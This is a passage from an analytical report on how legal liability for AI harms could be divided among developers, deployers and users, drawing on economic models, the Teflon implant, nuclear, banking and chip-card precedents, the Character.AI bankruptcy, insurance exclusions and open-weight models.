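Making the doctor liable is better with the weaker system, because the doctor's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements. The stronger system makes fewer mistakes for a check to catch, so it is better to make the developer liable. The better choice changes from the doctor to the developer at a starting reliability of about 65%.

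A legislature that followed this reasoning would move liability from users to developers as AI improves. But the same model can be very reliable at one task and poor at another, so the best rule might differ between routine renewals and rare drug combinations. A statute with one rule for all AI products can't account for these differences, though a court that examines each case might.

Other arrangements have their own problems:

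- **Sharing the damages.** Giving the doctor a larger share improves her checking but reduces the developer's spending on accuracy.
- **Making the doctor liable unless she checked.** This can lead to too much checking, some of it only to shift the blame. If the system is good enough that doctors stop checking, the developer no longer owes anything and stops investing. A court also needs proof of the check, and a computer log can show that a doctor clicked "approve" without showing that she read the draft.
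- **Training doctors to check better.** This sounds harmless, but the developer may respond by making the system less accurate than it should be, because it expects the doctor to catch more of the errors.

Much of the difficulty arises because the doctor can't see how accurate the system is. If she could, making her liable would produce both the right checks and the right investment, much as Hay and Spier found for products whose safety buyers can observe. Independent testing could therefore strengthen the case for making users liable. The tests would have to cover the right task, since a clinic can learn little about wrong doses from a low rate of cheating on computing work.

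### Whether safety pays for the developer

A developer that isn't liable may still invest in safety if its customers are liable and will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how well this works when one developer supplies several competing firms.

The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety, for example on collecting training data. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training, and then the firms compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. Each firm's data is more useful for its own products, while the developer's data benefits every firm.

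The developer spends money on safety before it negotiates fees with the firms. A safer model is worth more to the firms, but the developer collects only part of that extra value because the two sides divide it according to bargaining power. The developer may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately.

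Tsoy's formulas show how large the gap can be. Suppose the firms pay flat subscriptions plus the cost of computing, and also do some safety training themselves. If the developer has half the bargaining power, and doubling the benefit of its safety data takes four times as much data, it will build up only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profits.

The finished products may be no less safe, because each firm adds its own training until it reaches the level of safety it wants. But ten firms then each pay for work that the developer could have done once. The products are also less safe if the developer could have trained the model past the level where the firms stop.

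Competition pushes firms to spend more on safety, because having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals. As a result, firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful, because those profits don't reflect harm to consumers that the firms don't pay for.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer charges higher fees, and nobody's profit or spending on safety changes. This is Coase's result again, and it contradicts the clinic example, in which the division of damages decided whether the training took place. The results differ because Tsoy lets the developer and each firm negotiate the fee and the firm's safety spending together, while the clinic example rules out such deals.

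Adding new liability changes behaviour in two opposing ways. It makes accidents cost more, which is a reason to prevent them, but it also makes the product earn less, which leaves less reason to invest in it. The first effect is stronger when most of the new cost comes from accidents that training can prevent.

### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a safety floor below the level firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher floor never reduces safety as long as everyone stays in the market. According to Tsoy, Laufer's result differs because Laufer's model uses simplified cost formulas and doesn't directly represent competition between firms or the bargaining process.

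The timing of the bargain seems particularly important. In Laufer's model, the companies settle the revenue share before they invest, so the firm can't demand a better share when the developer stops investing, even though the firm's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.09. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the developer invests. If the developer leaves the safety work to the firms, its AI model is less valuable and they pay less for it.

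Which economic model fits better probably depends on the customer. Tsoy's assumption is close to the position of a large bank, which can compare AI models before it signs and demand a discount for one that needs a lot of extra work. A small firm that has built its product around one AI model and pays list prices is closer to the firm in Laufer's model, at least until it can afford to switch. So a weak duty on deployers is more likely to backfire where they are small and dependent on one supplier.

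### What would test the models

All of these models assume that companies understand their own costs, predict each other's behaviour correctly and care mainly about money. They also assume that regulators or courts enforce the rules without mistakes and that the liable party can pay any damages due. Each of the main models has a single developer, although Tsoy argues that adding competitors would mostly lower fees and leave safety spending unchanged. He also limits his results to ordinary errors and excludes catastrophes, so they are of little use for judging a one-in-ten chance of a $40m disaster.

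None of the papers tests its predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues built a formal model partly because they consider testing every possible rule in practice prohibitive. But the predictions differ enough that data could help choose between them.

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Team problem | A developer with a smaller share of the damages spends less on safety | Its spending stays the same when its share falls, with no side payments |
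| Laufer and colleagues | After a weak duty on deployers alone, developers release less safe models | New models are as safe as before, and deployers don't have to add more |
| De Chiara and colleagues | When liability moves to developers, accuracy improves and users' checking changes | Neither changes |
| Tsoy | When liability moves to developers, fees rise but safety spending stays the same | Safety spending changes and fees don't |

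Colorado's coming ban on indemnities for a company's own part in unlawful discrimination offers one chance to check Tsoy's prediction. If he is right, developers will raise their fees and test for bias about as much as before. If the companies can't bargain as easily as he assumes, developers will probably test more.

Researchers would need to know what developers spend on safety for each model, what deployers pay for access, how many hours people spend reviewing output, and how many injuries occur per thousand uses. Companies publish little of this. Independent safety tests could partly replace the spending figures if testers ran the same tests on models released before and after the law changed.

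Developers would be harder to study than deployers. A developer usually sells the same model in many places, so there is no version unaffected by Colorado's law to use for comparison, and models improve from year to year for reasons unrelated to liability. But a lender in Colorado and a similar lender in Utah may use the same model under different laws. If only the Colorado lender changed how many decisions its staff reviewed, the law would be a likely cause.

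## What other industries show

Several industries have changed who pays for harm along a supply chain, and how companies responded is better evidence than a model's prediction. After mass lawsuits, some suppliers stopped selling to medical implant makers. Nuclear law shields suppliers from almost all liability. Banks, shops and card companies have repeatedly moved the cost of fraud among themselves and their customers.

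### A five-cent component

Vitek's jaw implants each contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and 1,605 patients and their spouses then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money than anyone else they could sue. DuPont won every case that went to trial. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, this took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40m, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. DuPont would have had to sell Teflon for 800 million implants to take in that much.

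The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect such suppliers, gives lower figures of less than $100 for the Teflon and several million dollars for legal costs. On either account, legal costs made the business unprofitable.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. About 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

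Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material varies evenly from nothing to $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. The supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half the makers buy. If each sale also brings 40 cents of expected legal costs, the best price is 70 cents and only 30% buy. Once the expected legal costs exceed $1, no maker would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves.

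Leaving the implant market cost the real suppliers almost nothing, because their sales of polymers (plastics and similar materials) to implant makers were worth about 0.005% of their sales to other industries.

An implant was worth far more than the Teflon in it, so implant makers could in principle have paid DuPont much more to accept the risk, as Coase's argument suggests they would have. But the two sides would have had to agree on the size of the risk just after a disaster that neither had expected. A separate contract with each small buyer would also have cost a lot compared with the profit on the material.

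### What happened to new implants

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They sorted 46,645 patents into about 2,700 narrow technical categories and left out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed.

Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other categories. After 1990, the other categories averaged 2.06, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They actually averaged about 0.98, 36% lower. The gap grew as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990.

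Several further comparisons make it less likely that patients' fear of implants or implant makers' own fear of lawsuits caused the fall.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications to sell the highest-risk implants and other high-risk devices | Implants about 50% below the expected level |
| Patents by American and foreign firms | American firms' implant patents fell further |
| Number of operations with and without implants | No significant difference in trend |
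| Polymer patents, including DuPont's | No decline |

Foreign implant makers faced the same American product liability law when they sold in the United States, but they could buy materials more easily from suppliers elsewhere. If fear of lawsuits against implant makers had caused the whole fall in patents, foreign firms' patents should have fallen about as much as American firms' patents.

The last row shows who bore the cost. DuPont kept inventing polymers because it had many other customers, while the implant makers lost materials they couldn't easily replace. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1bn a year. That figure doesn't fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused if they had existed.

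The implant result concerns an unexpected risk that fell on large suppliers with very little to gain, so it doesn't show that liability generally discourages innovation. Two earlier large studies found that, on average, more liability went with more research spending and more patents, partly because companies look for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices.

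### Letting suppliers out of lawsuits early

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which became law in August 1998. Existing law already favoured component suppliers like DuPont, so the problem was the cost of winning hundreds of lawsuits.

The bill that the House Judiciary Committee sent to the House protected a supplier unless it had made or sold the implant or had delivered materials that didn't meet the agreed specifications. A supplier could ask the court to dismiss the case at the start, usually on written statements alone, without handing over large numbers of internal documents. If the trial against the implant maker later showed that the supplier's negligence had contributed to the injury, the court could in some circumstances bring the supplier back into the case. A supplier with the same owner as the implant maker could also have to pay if the maker lacked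 the money.

Supply recovered slowly. A year after the law passed, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement. Galasso and Luo found that American firms' implant patents took four or five years to return to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. They call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers were also finding other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

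The case is a good reason not to expose a supplier that gains very little to liability for the whole of a large harm. It supports dividing liability according to profit less strongly, because a rule based on control would also have excused DuPont.

Dividing liability according to profit could have repeated part of the problem. DuPont's share of any award would have been negligible, but it might still have had to appear in 651 lawsuits and produce its accounts so that courts could calculate it. A profit rule for AI would therefore need a minimum share below which a company could leave the case at once.

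### Nuclear power and the shielded supplier

Nuclear law goes further than the 1998 Act and protects even a supplier whose faulty part causes an accident. Most countries with reactors make the plant's operator responsible to the public whoever was at fault, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. In the United States, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's cover still pays the damages.

The American system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because utilities and reactor suppliers wanted limits on their liability before they would build commercial plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover:

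- **Insurance for the site.** Each plant must buy $500m of private liability insurance, the most available.
- **A shared fund.** If the damage exceeds $500m, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay equal amounts, up to $158m per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5%.

Together these provide about $16.3bn for an accident at one reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Owners pay at most $24.7m a year per reactor into the fund, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

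Suppose a faulty pump causes an accident with $10bn of damage to the public. The plant's insurer pays the first $500m, and the owners of 95 reactors pay the other $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor therefore pays only 1% of the public's losses, although it also loses its reactor. The pump's manufacturer pays none of the public's losses, unless a contract lets the owner recover some of the money from it.

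So liability to the public gives the pump manufacturer little reason to make better pumps. Their quality has to depend mostly on government licensing and inspection, along with the operator's own checks on what it buys. The shared fund also gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' plants. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators set up a body to inspect and grade their plants, although fear of losing public support probably motivated them at least as much as the shared fund did.

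The system has never been severely tested, since no American accident has used up the first layer. Three Mile Island, the costliest, led to about $71m of payments. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. If an accident at three American reactors caused the same damage, liability would be capped at $47.8bn, leaving more than $42bn uncovered.

Critics call the limits on nuclear liability a subsidy, while supporters reply that victims are more certain to be paid than they would be through an ordinary lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service considers the limits crucial to the industry's start in the 1950s. But nobody can observe the same industry without them, so the closest comparison is India.

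### India's fifteen-year exception

India's 2010 nuclear liability law also made the operator pay victims without proof of fault, but gave it an unusually broad right to recover the money afterwards. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, the operator could recover from a supplier if a contract allowed it, if the supplier had provided defective equipment or materials, or if someone had deliberately caused the damage. The ground covering defects was the controversial one because it applied even if the contract did not provide for recovery.

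A 2008 agreement with the United States opened India to foreign reactors, but the expected American and French sales didn't follow. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that foreign suppliers considered the liability risk commercially unacceptable. A 2015 insurance pool failed to reassure them, partly because of the insurance's expected cost.

In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which removed defective equipment as a ground for an operator to recover from a supplier. *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026) stresses that an operator can still recover if its contract with the supplier says so. Describing the reform as the end of supplier liability can obscure this. The right of recourse used to be compulsory, and now the two companies negotiate it.

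| | 2010 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays victims first | Operator | Operator |
| Recourse if a contract provides it | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse for defective equipment without such a contract | Yes | No |
| Recourse for deliberate damage | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's maximum liability for a large reactor | About $180m | Up to about $360m, depending on size |
| Victims' claims against the operator under other laws | Possible | Removed |

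The government pays above the operator's limit. The last row of the table matters more to victims than the change in recourse, which affects only the companies.

LiveLaw's *Shared Liability* argues that the old right of recourse gave suppliers an important reason to make safe equipment, and that they may now face no consequences for defects. This claim is too strong when an operator can insist on a recourse clause, but more convincing when the operator urgently needs a reactor and has few suppliers to choose from.

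India's experience supports the claim that some suppliers will stay away if they can't limit their liability, but it can't show how much of the delay the law caused. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* notes that only state-owned companies could run nuclear plants, which was a separate barrier. Price was another barrier. CSIS cites an official estimate of more than 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power, compared with 3.1 to 3.5 rupees in recent auctions for solar power with storage. Russia's state nuclear company kept building reactors in India under the 2010 law, which suggests that a supplier with government backing could tolerate the risk.

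The reform won't settle the question quickly either. The government published draft rules in August 2026 and invited comments until 4 September, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). The reform also opened the industry to private companies, so if American companies now sell reactors in India, either change could be the reason. The contracts may be more informative. If operators get suppliers to accept some liability for defects, the compulsory right was less necessary than its defenders thought.

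### Disputed withdrawals from cash machines

Shielding a company from losses can also make it careless. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found an example in how British and American banks handled customers who denied making a withdrawal.

In the United States, a 1978 law generally required the bank to prove that the customer had authorised a disputed withdrawal. A customer who promptly reported a lost or stolen card could lose at most $50. In a 1980 New York case, Dorothy Judd denied making $800 of withdrawals, and the judge believed her despite the computer records Citibank produced.

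When customers reported withdrawals they hadn't made, British banks usually told them that the system was secure, so they must be mistaken or lying. John Munden, a police officer, complained to his building society about such withdrawals in 1992, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996 after the building society refused to let his expert examine its computer systems.

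British banks seemed to have the better deal on liability, yet they spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They attributed this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson had found that many thefts exploited simple mistakes rather than breaking codes. One bank printed in its branch manual a test code that made a cash machine pay out ten banknotes, and thieves eventually used it.

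The two countries differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the implant study. The fraud figures are also uncertain, because a bank that rejects a complaint may not record a fraud. But that would make British fraud look lower than it was, so it can't explain why the recorded figure was higher.

The comparison also shows why spending is a poor measure of safety. A bank can buy expensive equipment and ignore the complaints that would reveal a fault, and a developer could likewise spend heavily on safety research but not investigate its customers' reports. Britain has since changed its rules, and under regulations from 2009, a record that someone used the right card and PIN isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised a payment.

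### The 2015 chip-card rule

American card companies later used liability deliberately to spread a precaution, the chip in payment cards. Criminals could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip was much harder to copy. A chip helped only if the bank put one in the card and the shop had a terminal that could read it, so each had a reason to wait for the other.

Until October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. A new rule then put the loss on whichever side lacked chip technology. The shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only magnetic stripes. The bank still paid if the card had no chip or if both sides had the technology.

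Visa reported that the number of American shops and other locations accepting its chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in mid-2019, about 80% of the total. Losses from counterfeit cards at locations that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

These figures come from a company that promoted the change, and they leave out shops that hadn't upgraded. Banks and shops were also already preparing for chips, so the rule probably didn't cause the whole increase. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, had a later deadline, which the card companies postponed from 2017 to 2020 and then to 2021. Many stations put off the work until the deadline approached.

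Criminals also moved to places where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve estimated American card fraud just before and after the change:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote, such as online | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.08bn | $7.48bn |

Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened without chip cards. Still, a rule that rewards one precaution does little to reduce harm that the precaution can't prevent.

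Under the card companies' rule, liability for counterfeit fraud did not depend on profit, so a grocer with thin margins and a jeweller with large ones owed the same for the same counterfeit purchase. The rule did depend on each side being able to act to prevent fraud, and some shops couldn't. A Florida grocery business sued the card companies in 2016, complaining that it had bought chip terminals but had to pay for fraud while it waited for the industry to certify them.

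Britain adopted a different division in October 2024 for cases where a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim's bank generally has to refund up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. The victim's bank can question a suspicious payment and the receiving bank can refuse accounts to criminals, so an equal split gives both a reason to act, as in the clinic example.

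### Where AI differs

An AI developer can resemble DuPont, but it often has much more money at stake and much more control. The table compares DuPont with a developer that runs its model on its own computers and a developer that lets anyone download its model.

| | DuPont | Developer that runs the model | Developer that gives the model away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the product | Five cents per implant | $6m of the software firm's $10m revenue in the clinic example | Often nothing |
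| Can see how customers use it | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Can correct it after supplying it | No | Yes | Only by releasing a new version |
| Can charge more for risky uses | With difficulty | Yes | No |

The developer's larger payment makes it less likely to withdraw than DuPont was. If the developer in the clinic example had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $0.6m on safety training and owe patients another $2m, assuming that the software firm then stopped paying for pharmacists. Its $1m profit would become a $1.6m loss. To break even, it would need to raise its fee by $1.6m, or about 27%, whereas DuPont would have had to multiply its price thousands of times. The software firm and the clinics together gain $9m a year, so they could afford the increase.

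Developers could still leave particular markets. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where their result might apply, because large suppliers serve many industries, harm is hard to predict, and many customers are start-ups that could go bankrupt. A developer that earns a tiny part of its revenue from clinics might forbid medical use after one large lawsuit. It would weigh the risk against its revenue from that market, so a high total profit wouldn't keep it there. A developer that gives its model away has no fee to raise to cover the risk, so its position is closer to DuPont's.

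Developers' continuing control over their models weakens the argument for shielding them completely from liability. DuPont could not repair Teflon already implanted in a patient's jaw, but a developer that learns of a dosing error can often change its model for every clinic at once. An AI version of the 1998 law could let a developer leave a lawsuit early when the fault clearly came from a deployer's data. It would have to keep the developer in the case if the developer knew of a fault in its own model and didn't correct it.

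Copying the nuclear system would be harder to justify. Nuclear operators are licensed utilities with compulsory insurance, and inspectors examine their equipment before and after it enters service. Many AI deployers are small, unlicensed firms. Putting all liability on either the developer or the deployer would weaken the other's reason to take precautions, as in the clinic example, and no comparable inspections would make up for it. The chip-card rule avoids this problem by making the side that lacks a precaution pay, but it works only if everyone can tell whether the precaution was taken. That is easy to check for a chip terminal but harder for safety training, because companies can disagree about how much is enough.

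Cash machines are a closer comparison for evidence. A developer that runs its own model may hold the only full record of which version produced an answer and what instructions and filters applied. A clinic that has to prove the model was at fault is then in much the same position as Munden before his appeal. The United States put the burden of proof on the bank, which held the records, and a court could do the same with a developer that refuses to disclose its own.

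## Whether the party held liable can pay

Good records help a victim win a lawsuit, but the victim can collect only what the losing side can pay. A firm that can't pay also has less reason to prevent the harm. Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a software firm has $10m in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $10m a year. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of $10m, or $0.1m a year. It would refuse to spend $0.2m a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though each dollar would prevent $50 of expected harm.

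The size of the problem depends on whether the harm comes as many small injuries or one disaster. Suppose the software firm in the clinic example has $5m in assets and has to pay for everything. The pharmacist checks cost $0.3m a year and reduce expected harm by $1m, but that reduction could come about in several ways.

| What the checks achieve | Saving for a firm that can pay in full | Saving for a firm with $5m |
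|---|---|---|
| 100 fewer injuries a year, at $10,000 each | $1m | $1m |
| The chance of a $40m disaster falls from 10% to 7.5% | $1m | $0.125m |
| The disaster costs $30m instead of $40m | $1m | $0 |

The firm with $5m would hire pharmacists to prevent ordinary injuries but not a disaster. It gains nothing from making the disaster smaller, because it would go bankrupt either way.

Shavell found that limited assets weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Suppose a firm with $10m has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1bn loss, and a precaution costing $80,000 a year would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the firm skips the precaution because it can pay at most $10m, so halving the risk saves it only $50,000 a year in expected payments. Under negligence, the firm takes the precaution because doing so frees it from liability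 and saves it the full $100,000. The usual drawbacks of negligence still apply.

### Moving liability up and risk down

Suppose the firm with $10m uses a model from a developer with $2bn. If victims can collect the remaining $990m from the developer, the developer expects to pay $9.9m a year. It will therefore either insist that the firm take the $0.2m precaution or pay for the precaution itself. Hay and Spier's proposal that manufacturers cover what users can't pay relies on the same incentive.

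A company can gain by moving risk into a poorer one if the law holds only the poorer one liable. A company with $2bn could put a dangerous product in a subsidiary with $10m and cut its expected payments from $10m to $0.1m a year, without making anything safer. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated in 1990 that efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

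A 1998 Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel found that those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% after the decision. The subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution control, not increased production.

Liability based on profit is more likely to fall on a company that can pay. If a parent company collects its subsidiary's earnings through licence fees, a court that follows the profit will reach the parent, while a court that asks only who ran the product may reach a subsidiary with no money. But a profit rule would charge nothing to a start-up that loses money, and such start-ups often cannot pay damages.

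### Character.AI and Google

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7bn in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, and it hired both founders and some of their staff. Siegler calls the deal a "hackquisition" in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026). Character.AI kept the app and the liability for it. Press reports at the time said most of the money went to shareholders, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer alone made hundreds of millions of dollars.

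No public evidence shows that Google chose this structure to avoid injury claims. Commentators more often suggested that it wanted to avoid a merger review. But most of the money had left Character.AI before Megan Garcia sued over her son's death that October. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children.

Google argued that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims against Google go ahead on two grounds, neither of which depended on how much Google had gained. Under the component-supplier rule, Garcia alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app. She also alleged that Google knew the technology was dangerous and helped anyway, by supplying the computing services the app needed. The judge had to assume at this stage that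 the allegations were true, so her ruling did not establish that Google was liable.

No court decided whether Google should pay. In January 2026 Google, Character.AI and its founders agreed to settle with families in the four states. They didn't disclose the terms or how they divided the cost.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company's filings described a business that was unsustainable even without the lawsuits. In 2025 it spent $10m a month on computing, while its revenue peaked at $5.3m a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

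The lawsuits frightened buyers away. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a search for a buyer that began in August 2025. Potential buyers consistently said that the legal and regulatory risk was too great.

Bankruptcy reduced that risk for buyers. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer wouldn't inherit them. Faisal reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) that the leading bid for the app rose at the December auction from $10m in cash to $24.7m, plus other consideration. Selling the business without its past liabilities probably raised the price, and the proceeds go to creditors, who can include victims.

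The table shows who received what, assuming that the court approves both sales. It was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

| Party | What it received or would receive |
|---|---|
| Google | A licence, the founders and some of the staff |
| Shareholders in 2024 | Most of Google's $2.7bn |
| Families who settled | Undisclosed sums |
| Disney | A licence and some of the company's own legal claims, for $20m |
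| Smirks and Pangs, an investment firm's purchase vehicle | The app, brand and AI models, for over $32m |
| Remaining creditors | A share of what is left |

The sale prices come from *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney also hired 66 of the company's last 86 employees, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026).

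### What remains for claimants

Character.AI had about $59.4m in the bank when it filed, and Disney still owed $12.5m of its $20m. The $24.7m in cash for the app brings the total to $96.6m. The company had been losing $8m to $9m a month, which would use up over $20m by the end of December. Roughly $75m might then remain before the fees of bankruptcy lawyers and bankers.

Character.AI had more than $50m of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. People with unsettled claims may still recover something, but nobody knows what those claims are worth, and injured users will compete with other creditors. The company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors includes Pennsylvania and Kentucky, both of which have sued it.

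Some victims may never file a claim. Character.ai doesn't regard its roughly 163 million past and present users as creditors, and it planned to tell them about the bankruptcy through its blog and app instead of writing to them (Rijo, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, 2026). An injured person who stopped using the app could miss the deadline for filing a claim.

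The estate might try to recover money that went to shareholders in 2024. American bankruptcy law can allow this if the company got too little in return for a payment and was either insolvent at the time or left with too little capital. The federal rule covers payments made within two years before the filing, and the Google deal came 26 months before it. State laws often allow four years, but the estate would have to prove that the deal left Character.AI insolvent or with too little capital.

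People who haven't settled can still sue Google, because bankruptcy generally protects only the bankrupt company. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't cancel victims' claims against other parties without the victims' consent.

Under a rule based on profit, Character.AI would have owed little or nothing, because it was losing money. Google would have owed something only if a court could work out what it earned from the licence, and that gain is mixed up with the rest of its AI business. Judge Conway's approach let victims seek damages from Google without this calculation.

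### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay when a company can't. Character.AI's insurers reimbursed it for certain legal settlements, according to its filings. But ordinary business policies have become less reliable cover for AI claims.

Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professionals and company directors, which applies to any claim arising from the use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said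 it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

Insurers worry that many claims will arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of causing $1m of harm. On average it will pay $10m a year. If the accidents are unrelated, it will pay more than $20m in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clinics use the same model and one faulty update causes all the accidents, the average is still $10m, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $1bn.

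Specialist policies fill part of the gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The company told the Financial Times that it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for every mistake.

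That condition leaves out an important group of victims. If the prescription assistant is as accurate as expected, the policy might not cover the $1m of harm that remains after both precautions.

Model developers have trouble finding enough insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5bn, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover, to settle a copyright case brought by authors.

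### Models that anyone can download

Character.AI cut its costs partly by adapting freely downloadable open-weight models instead of training its own. If a company that uses such a model injures someone and goes bankrupt, the victim can seek compensation only from the model's developer, which may have earned nothing from the company and may never have heard of it.

Suppose a stranger downloads a free model, removes its safeguards and uses it to defraud pensioners of $5m. If the police can't find him, the pensioners have nobody to sue except the developer and perhaps the website that hosted the model. Under a profit rule, neither would owe anything if neither earned anything from that copy.

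The case for making the developer pay is that publishing the model was its last good chance to prevent the harm, because it can't withdraw copies that people already have. Some developers of free models are also very rich and expect to profit from them indirectly.

Making the developer of a free model liable for the harm it causes would mean that the developer's liability grew with the model's popularity while its income from the model stayed at zero. If a million people downloaded a model and each copy caused an average of $2 of harm a year, the university laboratory that released it would owe $2m a year. It would probably stop publishing, and everyone who used the model harmlessly would lose it. The EU's product liability directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

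Negligence seems a better rule for this case than strict liability. A court could ask whether the developer tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and whether the danger was serious enough to keep the model private. The developer might answer that a similar free model was already available, so the fraud would have happened anyway. That is a fair defence for one developer, but if ten developers could all use it, none would pay for a risk they had created together.

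California's highest court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken a harmful pregnancy drug couldn't tell which company had made it. The court let them collect from the manufacturers according to market share. Free models have no sales to count, so a court would need another measure, such as downloads, but one download can be copied any number of times.

When a business uses the model, a simpler answer is to make the business pay first. It chose the model, earns money from it and has saved the fee it would have paid for a commercial one. It can spend part of that saving on insurance.

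British motor insurance offers a precedent for compensating people harmed by users who can't be traced. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers. A levy on motor insurers funds it, so insured drivers pay a little more to cover the others. An AI fund could likewise collect a levy from paid services, but their customers would then pay for harm caused by free models, and the levy would give the developers of those models no reason to be careful.

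### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

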